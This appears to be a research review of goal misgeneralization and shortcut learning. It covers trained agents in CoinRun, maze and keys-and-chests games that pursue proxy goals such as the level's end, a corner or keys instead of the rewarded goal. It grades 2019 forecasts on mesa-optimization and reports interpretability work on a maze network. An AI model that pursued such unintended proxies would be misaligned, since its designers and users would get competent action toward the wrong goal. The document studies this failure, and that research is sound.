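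Bell and colleagues made one such dataset themselves. It contains animals and plants from Asia and Europe, with the continent correlated with the label. They first found that a linear classifier could identify the continent from a pretrained network's features no better than chance. As they expected, the correlation had little effect, with a K of only 0.22. The forecast was fair because they measured ease separately from the outcome, but it was also easy to make, since a network can't use a feature it can't detect.

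*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on stacked pairs of pictures, with a core feature in one half and a spurious feature that matched the label perfectly in the other. The spurious feature was easier than the core feature in one version and harder in another. The paper then tested each network with the spurious half blanked out. Accuracy stayed above 98% when the spurious feature had been the harder one, but fell to about 50%, which is chance, when it had been the easier one.

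In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks to name digits whose colour matched the digit 99% of the time. They then swapped the roles, training networks to name the colour with the digit as the spurious feature. They did the same with photographs of objects and types of image corruption. The features were uncorrelated in the test images.

| Network must name | Spurious feature | Accuracy, trained without the correlation | Accuracy, trained with it |
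|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 96.4% | 50.3% |
| Colour | Digit | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Object | Corruption | 80.0% | 22.7% |
| Corruption | Object | 99.6% | 98.3% |

The spurious feature did serious damage only when it was colour or corruption, not when it was the digit or object. Nam and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature is harmful only when it is easier than the intended one, but their reasoning is circular because they infer which is easier from the damage. The third column avoids this problem because it shows how well networks learn each feature when the other is uninformative. By that measure, colour is easier than the digit and corruption is easier than the object, which correctly predicts all four results. Predictivity alone would have wrongly predicted no serious damage when the digit or object was the intended feature, since the intended feature was always more predictive.

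Kirichenko and colleagues made the same swap on Waterbirds. They trained pretrained ResNet-50s to name the background, with the bird as the spurious feature.

| Match between bird and background in training | Worst group, naming the bird | Worst group, naming the background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 93.2% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 36.1% |

Here the damage was nearly the same in both directions. With a 100% match, the two tasks have identical training images and labels, so the last row in effect shows the same kind of network scored in two ways. If the worst groups are the ones where bird and background conflict, the networks followed the bird in about 38% of one such group and 64% of the other, so they had no clear preference for the background.

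This differs from Hermann and colleagues' conclusion that the background is more available than the bird. Pretraining may explain the difference, since it greatly reduced reliance on the background in the earlier comparison. For pretrained networks, at least, the Waterbirds results fit the view that the training data determines which feature a network relies on, because worst-group accuracy fell steadily as the match between bird and background increased, whichever feature was spurious. A prediction that these networks would misuse the background because backgrounds are easy would have been right about the shortcut, but swapping which feature was spurious gives little support to that explanation.

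## CoinRun and the forecasts written before it

The networks discussed so far gave one answer to each picture or sentence. An agent instead takes a series of actions in an environment such as a video game, and reinforcement learning makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. If something else in the game always accompanies the reward, the agent may learn to pursue that instead. This goal is called a proxy, and it coincides with the rewarded goal in training but can differ from it later.

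The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a game in which the agent must collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, where a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a proxy instead of the rewarded goal. The case is a useful test of the idea that networks prefer easy features, because several people recorded their expectations of such agents in 2019, before anyone had demonstrated the failure.

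To distinguish this failure from a loss of competence, Langosco and colleagues compared how probable an agent's path was if it was heading for some goal and if it was reacting mechanically to whatever was in front of it. They tested the method on paths they generated by fixed rules in a 20 × 20 grid. A path to the place where the goal used to be was about 8 million (e^15.9) times as probable if the agent was heading for a goal. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had a 7% probability of being goal-directed. The calculation is impractical in large environments, so in the video games they inferred the goal from where the agents went.

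### What people expected in 2019

In June 2019, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues analysed what they called mesa-optimization, in which a trained network is itself an optimizer, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They worried that such a network might optimize for something other than what it was trained on. Langosco and colleagues cite this work when they warn that it may be very hard to predict which objective a system will learn if complex tasks are full of proxies.

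Evan Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* then suggested ways to study the problem in practice, such as finding agents that competently pursue a proxy and checking whether different inductive biases lead to different proxies. Hubinger described one experiment in more detail. An agent learns to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow marks the end. It is then put in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might get lost, go to the end as intended, or go to the arrow.

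Langosco and colleagues cite this maze proposal as from 2020, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) dates it to September 2019. The earlier date fits better, because Matthew Barnett, who made his own proposal that month, described Hubinger's as a few days old. Either way, the maze proposal came before the first results, which appeared in June 2021.

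Hubinger expected agents to gravitate towards proxies that are easier to optimise for and simpler to specify in terms of the input. Hubinger explicitly presented these as hypotheses and wanted an environment that could test them. The two criteria can favour different proxies. For example, a green arrow may be simple to specify in pixels, while always heading for the same corner may be easier to do. Hubinger did not rank the criteria or say how to measure either.

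Hubinger also warned against a trivial demonstration. If experimenters build an environment in which two goals always earn the same reward, nobody should be very surprised when the agent learns the unintended one. A more convincing demonstration would use an environment not designed to make the goals indistinguishable.

Rohin Shah (not the Shah who was first author of the study with stacked digits and vehicles) thought it "basically inevitable" that ordinary training would lead to some wrong goal, but was less sure that existing networks would stay competent. If only the arrow moved, Shah thought the agent would probably still navigate well, either to the end of the maze or to the arrow. If the maze was also larger, Shah expected the agent to fail completely.

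Barnett proposed a game called keys and chests. The agent walks around a maze and picks up every key it touches. When it reaches a chest, it uses up a key to open it, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training, chests greatly outnumber keys, so an agent that goes from key to key will run into chests along the way. Barnett hoped the agent would learn to collect as many keys as possible. In a maze with many keys and few chests, it would then spend all its time on keys and earn nothing. This was the most specific of the 2019 forecasts, since Barnett named the proxy and predicted how completely it would dominate the agent's behavior.

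One reader of Barnett's proposal thought the failure would be more likely if the agent could see only the squares around it. An agent that saw the whole maze could more easily learn to go to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, a strategy that works for any number of keys.

### The agent that runs past the coin

Neither proposal mentioned CoinRun. It belongs to Procgen, a collection of simple games in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which varied in many ways but always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

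They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. When 2% of levels (about 2,000) had such coins, the agents went for the coin much more reliably. One reader of the graph in the project's first write-up, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), estimated that failures fell by about a factor of three. In Waterbirds, 5% of the training images are exceptions, and networks still misuse the background. If agents strongly preferred moving right, 2% might not have been enough to change their goal. But the comparison with Waterbirds is loose, because an agent that runs past the coin loses the entire reward for that level, and 2,000 coin positions may be hard to memorise.

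An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so they had not ignored the coin completely. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method, and their agents earned nearly the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible. A forecast that agents would ignore the coin entirely would therefore have been about right for Shah's agents and slightly too strong for Langosco's.

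The agents have an actor and a critic built on shared layers. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, which helps train the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

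Next, they made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. But the actor went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far. The critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor, part of the same network, had learned to move right. A forecast that "the network" will learn the easiest proxy is therefore incomplete.

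Inspecting an agent on ordinary levels could also have misled a forecaster. Earlier researchers had built tools that show which parts of the screen raise the critic's estimate, and the coin seemed to raise it on ordinary CoinRun levels. When jbkjr and Langosco used these tools on levels where the coin had been moved, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the tools, pointed out that the two sets of levels came from slightly different versions of the game, which may explain part of the change.

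jbkjr and Langosco suggested that agents learn to run to the end because this is simple in terms of actions: just keep moving right. The 2022 paper adds that proxies may use simpler features than the intended goal or bring more frequent feedback. Both explanations are plausible, but they appeared together with the results, and nobody had measured ease. One way to measure it would be to reward some agents for reaching a randomly placed coin and others for reaching the end of a level without a coin, then compare how much training each group needs. Without a measurement like this, the principle could also have explained the opposite result, since a coin is a small, distinctive object that a network might easily learn to detect.

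### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues also adapted Hubinger's maze. They trained an agent, a mouse, with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to that corner.

Here the agent followed the location rather than the visible object, the reverse of Hubinger's illustration, in which the agent followed a visible arrow. Hubinger offered the arrow as a possibility, not a firm forecast, and the mazes differ in other ways, but anyone who had used the illustration to predict which feature the agent would follow would have been wrong.

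Hubinger's intended goal was the end of the maze, while Langosco and colleagues intended the cheese. If they had intended the corner, the same mouse would have succeeded. Someone who predicts that agents will learn "the wrong goal" is partly predicting what the designers will call wrong. Someone who bases a prediction on ease has to say whether agents find locations or objects easier, whatever the designers intended. The intention is not always obvious even to people. One reader of Hubinger's proposal couldn't tell whether the agent was meant to reach the arrow or the exit.

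Rohin Shah's forecast did better. Langosco and colleagues changed only the position of the cheese, and the mouse still navigated well. They reported no test in mazes larger than the training ones, so the other half of his forecast remains untested.

The mouse kept using the corner even when this no longer worked perfectly in training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. (A network trained with the cheese in a 5 × 5 region later became the subject of a detailed study of its internal workings.)

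A little variety in the goal's position changed what agents learned more in CoinRun than in the maze. Rohin Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. This doesn't fit well with the explanation based on simple actions. Finding the corner of a maze takes more complicated actions than moving right, so the corner should have been the easier proxy to unlearn. The difference could instead come from how much extra travel each proxy causes. A mouse that reaches the corner is already close to any cheese in a small region around it, while a CoinRun agent that jumps over a coin has to turn back.

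### Colour over shape

In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent couldn't rely on location. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding trials where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The results were similar in an earlier version of the test, where an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

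A measure of how easily features can be decoded could have predicted this. In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen found that colour was easier to decode than shape in untrained networks. But the 2019 maze proposals did not mention colour, and Hermann and Lampinen used different networks and images.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined the result with more than 1,000 agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that the original agents saw a shrunken screen in which lines disappeared about 50% of the time and gems about 20%, so the gem was often easier to see, whatever its colour. They built a simpler 5 × 5 maze that removed this difference in visibility and trained 100 agents on a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many agents preferred the line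 and others preferred the gem.

Their explanation is that computers store colour as separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can find a yellow line by its red value, its green value or both, and which it learns to use is arbitrary. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this on a plain black background, where a red line is invisible in the green channel. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

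Another of their experiments is evidence against a general preference for colour over shape. They trained 512 agents on a white line, then gave them a choice between a white gem and a yellow line. Only one competent agent strongly preferred the gem. A yellow line contains as much red and green as a white one, so an agent that looks for either channel would detect both objects. "Colour beats shape" therefore predicted the original test well but slightly different tests poorly. A more accurate forecast would have specified a colour channel, but the channel an agent used depended on the seed.

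### More keys than chests

Langosco and colleagues built Barnett's game with twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in testing. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half the keys. The game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them.

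Barnett had named the right proxy but overestimated how strongly the agent would pursue it. The agent still opened some chests, and its reward was much lower than in training but not zero. Barnett had also suggested comparing the agent with two hand-written programs, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible. Langosco and colleagues did not report this comparison, so it is hard to say how close the agent came to pure key collecting.

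Barnett had called key collecting a simple objective, but the argument for it came mostly from the training environment, where an agent surrounded by chests has no need to look for them. The penalty for detours was also small, because Langosco and colleagues discounted rewards by 0.1% per step, so reaching a chest 100 steps later reduced its value by only about 10%. The most successful specific forecast of 2019 therefore depended more on what training rewarded than on what is easy for networks to learn.

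### Grading the 2019 forecasts

| Forecast | Grade | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training leads to some wrong goal (Rohin Shah) | Some shortcut | Right in all four environments |
| Existing networks can competently pursue a proxy (Hubinger) | Some shortcut | Right |
| Agents favour proxies that are easier to optimise for and simpler to specify (Hubinger) | Which shortcut | Untested, because nobody measured either property |
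| The agent collects keys (Barnett) | Which shortcut | Right |
| The agent earns nothing when keys are plentiful (Barnett) | How far it dominates | Too strong |

Hubinger's warning about trivial demonstrations applies to the first row. In CoinRun and the other two mazes, the proxy and the intended goal matched perfectly in training, so the rewards did not favour the intended goal. Yet agents with different seeds made the same choice. If only chance had decided, some would have gone for the coin and others for the end of the level. This consistency is evidence of an inductive bias, but it does not show that the bias is towards easy goals. Keys and chests is less trivial because opening chests was the better goal even in training.

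Hubinger also forecast the order in which failures would appear. In Hubinger's side-effect case, pursuing the proxy brings about the intended result, as when a robot that likes sweeping makes a room clean. In the instrumental case, the agent achieves the intended result in order to get something else, such as a full dustpan. Hubinger expected the side-effect case to appear first because the instrumental case seems to require more planning. The CoinRun and keys-and-chests experiments both fit the side-effect case, since moving right leads to the coin and collecting keys makes it possible to open chests. Neither experiment was designed to produce the instrumental case, so they support only half of the forecast.

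Hubinger also thought an agent would need some kind of internal search to show the failure. Rohin Shah disagreed, arguing that simpler learned habits could also carry over to new settings. Langosco and colleagues agree that the failure can occur without internal search, and did not try to establish whether their agents were searching.

### Other agents with unintended goals

Rohin Shah and colleagues collected further examples. In one, an agent earns points for collecting apples, loses points when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, so shields were useful. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. It still collected some apples, so its goal lay somewhere between the intended one and pure shield collecting. Agents trained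 on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

In another example, which nobody had designed to show the failure, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. A partner that knew the order was often present in training, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When the experimenters substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it too and did worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe that it was losing points.

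The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Rohin Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknown variables. In each one, the model's replies were questions about the missing values, followed by the answer. When they then prompted it to evaluate "6 + 2", it replied with a question about what 6 was.

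Rohin Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the concept of goal misgeneralization does not predict whether an agent will learn the intended goal or another one, only that both are possible. They hope that a better understanding of inductive biases will allow such predictions. They also designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the collection can't show how common it is. To measure that, they suggest taking many features that stay fixed in training, varying each one in testing, and counting how often the agent has learned the wrong goal. Such a study would include the cases that the sceptic says are missing from the record.

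### When agents learn the intended goal

In the studies above, agents often learned the intended goal once training included enough levels in which the proxy failed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many such levels were needed in three grid games. Their agents saw the whole grid, so the failure in keys and chests can occur without a restricted view. The table shows roughly what share of training levels had to be of this kind for ordinary training to become robust.

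| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share of levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Rare exceptions may not be enough to stop an agent from learning the proxy. Suppose the best possible score in every level is 1, and an agent that pursues the proxy scores 1 in ordinary levels and 0 in the 1% where the proxy fails. Its average is 0.99, so if training stops once an agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this, but it shows only that the agent could end up with the proxy. They deliberately left inductive bias out of the theory, so it can't explain why cheese on a dish needs only a tenth as many exceptions as cheese in the corner. Networks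 may favour a location over an object more strongly than one object over another, but nobody measured this beforehand.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that repeatedly select levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly when the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more practice on those levels. Even when only 1% of the underlying levels had the cheese away from the corner, all of these methods produced agents that found it. In keys and chests, however, one method did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible score was wrong.

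Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, do include a preference for simplicity in their theory. They measure an agent's regret, the gap between its average score and the best possible one, and the complexity of its solution. Complexity is lower when more of the nearby weight settings work about equally well. An idealised learner starts with the simple solution and switches to the complex, higher-scoring one after about n episodes, where:

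n / ln n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

Suppose the intended goal is 100 units more complex than the proxy and scores 0.1 higher on average. The learner then switches from the proxy to the intended goal after about 9,100 episodes. If levels where the proxy fails are a tenth as common, the difference in score falls to about 0.01, and the learner switches after about 117,000 episodes. If there are no such levels, it never switches, as with the agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end.

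Elliott and colleagues tested the idea in an open grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The networks first learned to move up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. They then learned to take a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally, they learned to go straight to the cheese. Across 25 networks, the average complexity of these three stages was 28, 126 and 329. Complexity therefore rose each time the score improved, as the theory predicts.

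The first stage supports jbkjr and Langosco's suggestion that agents begin with rules that are simple in terms of actions. But Elliott and colleagues estimated complexity from networks that already followed each rule, so a forecaster could not have used their measure to predict which proxy would appear. The order also varied with the settings, and networks could skip the corner stage when future rewards counted for more and the cheese was more often in a random place. The formula describes the idealised learner, and nobody has worked out exactly how it relates to ordinary training.

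An agent's earlier training can also change which features it pursues. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on one coloured shape after another and scored how much they favoured each colour and shape. When two goals shared a feature such as red, later training strengthened the preference for red, and agents favoured the new shape much less than they would have without the earlier training. Reversing the order of the goals could significantly change what the agent pursued. A forecast based on how easy each feature is for an untrained network would be the same for both orders, so it couldn't predict this difference.

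## Does an agent learn one simple goal or several?

Most of the forecasts from 2019 described an agent with a single goal, such as collecting keys. But training could also produce an agent that pursues different goals in different situations. Forecasters would then have to predict when the agent pursues its easiest goal, as well as what that goal is. A maze network that was the subject of a rare set of public forecasts in 2023 seems to be an agent of this kind.

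### The 5 × 5 network and the call for forecasts

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks on their maze game. For one network, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. For the others, it was placed at random within a square region in that corner, ranging from 2 × 2 to 15 × 15. The 2023 forecasts concern the network trained with the 5 × 5 region, which has 15 convolutional layers and sees the whole maze at once. The mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares and have no loops, so only one shortest path connects any two squares. The mouse starts in the bottom left and earns a reward only by reaching the cheese. By the end of training, it reached the cheese in nearly every maze.

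In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Alex Turner (username TurnTrout) asked readers to forecast what this network would do when the cheese was elsewhere. His team had finished its first experiments on the network but not yet published them. The team worked from shard theory, the idea that rewards strengthen several separate influences on an agent's choices, each active in situations like those where it led to reward before. Turner promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive, which guards against selective reporting.

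Many of the questions concern the decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the upper right corner. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese is on the way to the corner. In those mazes, we can learn little about the mouse's goal from its route.

### What the forecasters expected

Forecasters commonly predicted that the mouse would go to the upper right unless it was near the cheese. One guessed that "near" would mean within about five squares, and that the effect would drop sharply beyond that. Part of the reasoning was that "go right" and "go to nearby cheese" are both simple rules. A convolutional network also applies the same filters everywhere, so it may learn to approach cheese anywhere more easily than only in the corner. This forecaster had talked to Turner's team about the results and warned that the answers might be partly spoiled.

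Another forecaster expected the network to learn several methods at once, including a habit of heading for the upper right and a way of tracing paths outwards from the cheese. The second method would work less well for cheese below or to the left of the mouse, because the network had little practice moving down or left in training.

A third forecaster expected the mouse to take the shortest path to the cheese in very small mazes and to go to the upper right first in very large ones, with an abrupt change at some size in between. They were 75% confident that in very large mazes the mouse would struggle to find cheese in the top left or bottom right.

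Turner also asked whether the network would turn out to have a single goal that it plans towards, several goals that depend on context, or something stranger than either. Five people gave figures:

| Forecaster | Single goal | Several goals | Something stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had talked to the team | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Expected several methods at once | 0.5% | No figure | 99% |
| Expected more cheese-seeking in small mazes or near the corner | 10% | 60% | 30% |
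| Expected a fixed habit of going up and right | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| May have answered after the results came out | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Four of the five thought a single goal was unlikely. The fifth gave it 80%, which is hard to reconcile with the 85% they gave to the team concluding that the network combines a part that pursues cheese with a part that pursues the corner.

### What the mouse did

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran the network in 10,000 random mazes for *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They discarded mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese inside the 5 × 5 region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

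They then tried to predict from the layout of a maze whether the mouse would get the cheese. They used logistic regression with distances in the maze as the features. Three distances were enough to predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy:

1. The straight-line distance from the cheese to the upper right corner.
2. The number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.
3. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

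The mouse was less likely to get the cheese when any of the three distances was larger. Always predicting "cheese" would have been wrong 28.6% of the time, and predicting from the distances reduced these errors by more than a third. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because the network's moves are partly random.

The first distance mattered most, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. The team's earlier post of the same title, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, March 2023), illustrates its effect with two mazes. In one, the mouse detours four squares for cheese near the corner. In the other, where the cheese is farther from the corner, the mouse doesn't detour even two squares.

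### Why straight-line distance is surprising

Suppose the cheese is worth C to the mouse and the corner is worth K, and that each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number slightly below 1. With the cheese c steps away and the corner k steps away, the mouse should turn towards the cheese if:

C × γ^c > K × γ^k

This formula includes only the numbers of steps. If two mazes have the same c and k, the mouse should make the same choice in both, even if the cheese is just behind a wall in one and on the far side of the maze in the other. If straight-line distance affects the mouse's choice, that is evidence against this simple account of its goals.

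Turner's team had predicted the effect. They reasoned that rewards had strengthened cheese-seeking when the cheese was close by, and that the network might generalise from closeness in the image as well as along the path. Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing for it. But the team reported the prediction only together with the result, so outsiders can't check what the team had predicted.

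The evidence for the effect is also weaker than it first appeared. The number of steps from the decision square to the cheese and the straight-line distance between them have a correlation of 0.89, so their effects are hard to separate. In the main sample, leaving out the straight-line distance lowered accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Peli Grietzer (2023), in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, reports that leaving it out did not lower accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Grietzer, who did the team's statistics, calls the evidence for this effect weak and the evidence for the other two strong. The objection to the simple account doesn't depend on this effect, because the strongest factor, the distance from the cheese to the corner, is also a straight-line distance.

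### A factor with the wrong sign

The March post had listed a fourth factor, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner. The team expected the mouse to choose the cheese more often when this distance was short, because the situation would then be more like training. The regression gave the opposite sign, as if the mouse were more drawn to the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner.

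Grietzer later attributed this to correlations between the distances. When the team used the fourth factor alone, it had the expected sign but predicted the outcome slightly worse than always answering "cheese". It was useful only in combination with other distances, where its sign flipped.

The signs of the weights can also mislead for another pair of distances. In a regression on six distances, the straight-line distance from cheese to corner had a weight of −2.522, while the number of steps from cheese to corner had a weight of +1.142. The two distances tend to rise together, and if both rise by one unit, their weighted sum falls by 1.380. The positive weight therefore only corrects the negative one, and isn't evidence that a longer walk from the cheese to the corner draws the mouse to the cheese.

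### Scoring the forecasts

Most of the public forecasts covered different mazes from the ones in these statistics, so the 71.4% can't be used to score them. For example, the forecaster who expected a fixed habit of going up and right would have been surprised if the mouse got more than 30% of cheeses placed in two particular quarters of the maze, but nobody reported that figure. The statistics also don't test the forecast about very small mazes. Mini and colleagues left out all mazes of 5 × 5 squares or less because they lie entirely within the training region. That forecast was likely to be right anyway, because the cheese had appeared everywhere in those mazes during training.

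The forecasts of a sharp change were less accurate. Grietzer found that the probability of getting the cheese changed fairly smoothly with distance, without a threshold. If so, the shift with maze size is probably gradual too, since distances are longer in larger mazes.

One set of answers can be compared directly with the outcome, because it covers the same network and excludes the same mazes. Turner asked whether the mouse would be more likely to take the cheese when each of ten distances was shorter, controlling for the others. The forecaster who expected the up-and-right habit answered for all ten. The table compares those answers with how well each distance predicted the outcome alone (always answering "cheese" scores 71.4%) and whether it had a stable effect alongside the others.

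| Distance | Credence | Accuracy alone | Stable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, steps | 92% | 73.2% | No |
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 90% | 77.3% | Yes |
| Cheese to 5 × 5 region, steps | 82% | 73.5% | No |
| Cheese to 5 × 5 region, straight line | 80% | 77.5% | No |
| Cheese to decision square, steps | 73% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 70% | 76.1% | Yes, on weak evidence |
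| Decision square to 5 × 5 region, steps | 40% | 70.8% | No |
| Decision square to 5 × 5 region, straight line | 40% | 70.8% | No |
| Decision square to corner, straight line | 35% | 71.2% | No |
| Decision square to corner, steps | 32% | 70.9% | No |

The forecaster gave at least 70% to all six distances that were useful alone and at most 40% to the four that were not. A common score for credences is the average squared gap between credence and outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster scores 0.08 on the "accuracy alone" column but 0.29, worse than always answering 50%, on the last column, which matches the forecast question more closely.

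The second score is harsh, because it penalises the forecaster three times for distances that nearly duplicate the correct 90% answer. The forecaster knew which features of a maze would matter, but not which version of each would hold up in the statistical analysis. Turner's own team expected the distance from the decision square to the corner to matter, and the outside forecaster did better on that point.

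The same forecaster gave a 40% chance that the effect of steps was an artefact. A mouse that moves partly at random has more chances to take a wrong turn on a long path, even if its preference for the cheese is unchanged. To check this, the team edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path without changing the straight-line distances. The mouse became less likely to make even the first move towards the cheese, so the effect was not just an artefact.

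Nobody in this exchange measured how easy any rule was to learn. Forecasters explained the strongest factor mainly by pointing to the training data, where the cheese was always near the corner. As with Barnett's keys and chests, knowing what training had rewarded was more useful than assuming that networks prefer easy goals.

### Two goals or one complicated goal

Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels (out of 128), about halfway through the network, whose activity marks the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity of these channels with activity recorded in another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single number in one of these channels often sent the mouse to a chosen part of the maze, though this did not work for every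 part.

The network can therefore locate the cheese even in mazes where the mouse ignores it. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examined the last convolutional layer, where many channels indicate a direction to move. These channels pointed along the path to the cheese when it was inside the 5 × 5 region, but often pointed towards the upper right when it was elsewhere. So the failure may arise between the layers that locate the cheese and those that choose a direction.

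Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context. A reader of the March post objected that one of the cheese channels, which the team described as part of a motivation, might only encode the network's estimate of the cheese's location. Turner replied that changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is would still count as redirecting its cheese-seeking. The experiments can't settle which description is right, because both predict that editing the channel will move the mouse.

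A single complicated goal could also explain much of the behaviour. Grietzer suggested a mouse that gains value on every turn from being near the corner and a fixed extra amount from reaching the cheese. It discounts the future and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. It would be more willing to fetch cheese near the corner because it would lose less value on the way. Grietzer doubted that this would fit the data in detail but had not tested it. Priorities that change as the mouse moves would be better evidence for separate goals, but the statistics can't show whether this happens because they cover only one choice per maze.

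It is therefore safer to say that the forecasts of a single simple goal failed than to say which of the other two answers was right. The team that judged the outcome had written the options and favoured one of them. The March post describes the agent's goals as richer than a combination of cheese and corner, and in some mazes the mouse went to neither, so those who answered "something stranger" have a reasonable claim to have been right.

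For predicting behaviour, the number of goals matters less than how behaviour depends on context. Predicting that the mouse would always miss the cheese, because the corner is the easiest goal, would have been right in 28.6% of these mazes, while predicting that it would always reach the cheese would have been right in 71.4%. Predictions based on the three distances were more accurate than either because they can vary from maze to maze, unlike those from a principle that names one easiest goal.

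### Other regions, other seeds

A single goal does describe some of the sister networks. Those trained with the cheese in a fixed square or a 2 × 2 region never pursued cheese outside the 5 × 5 corner region. Mini and colleagues ran the same regression on the networks for the 13 larger regions, with about 550 mazes each. In all 13, the mouse was less likely to get cheese that was farther from the corner or more steps from the decision square. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese had the expected sign in nine networks, no effect in three and the opposite sign in one. The first two effects were therefore consistent across networks, while the third is again doubtful.

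It is unclear whether context dependence would survive a different kind of training. A reader commenting on Grietzer's analysis predicted that modest changes, such as placing the cheese in two corners during training, would produce a mouse that nearly always finds it. Turner expected many slight changes to make little difference, noting that even the network trained on the 15 × 15 region sometimes goes to the corner, but thought that scattering the cheese over 25 random squares might well work. The reader also offered an even bet that DreamerV3, a newer learning algorithm, would get the cheese more than 90% of the time in the original set-up, a result that would have somewhat surprised Turner. Anyone with the code could test these forecasts.

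The random seed, as well as context, can change which goal an agent pursues. In the colour and shape experiments by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, some agents preferred a green line and others a yellow gem, though they differed only in their seeds. Ease can't explain that split, because the red and green channels carry the same information about the yellow line used in training, so neither should be easier to use. Ease might still explain why the agents relied on a colour channel at all, but nobody measured ease beforehand.

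A forecaster has to predict what share of such agents will prefer the gem, whereas for the maze network the task is to predict in which mazes it will go for the cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained only one network per region, so we can't tell from the maze study how much the network's behaviour in a given maze depends on the seed. The weight on steps to the cheese was −0.348 for the 5 × 5 network and −1.606 for the 6 × 6 one, but the difference could come from the region, the seed or the small sample of mazes. Turner reports that Mini retrained networks of the same design and saw similar behaviour, but gives no figures.

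## Language models: what was foreseen and what surprised researchers

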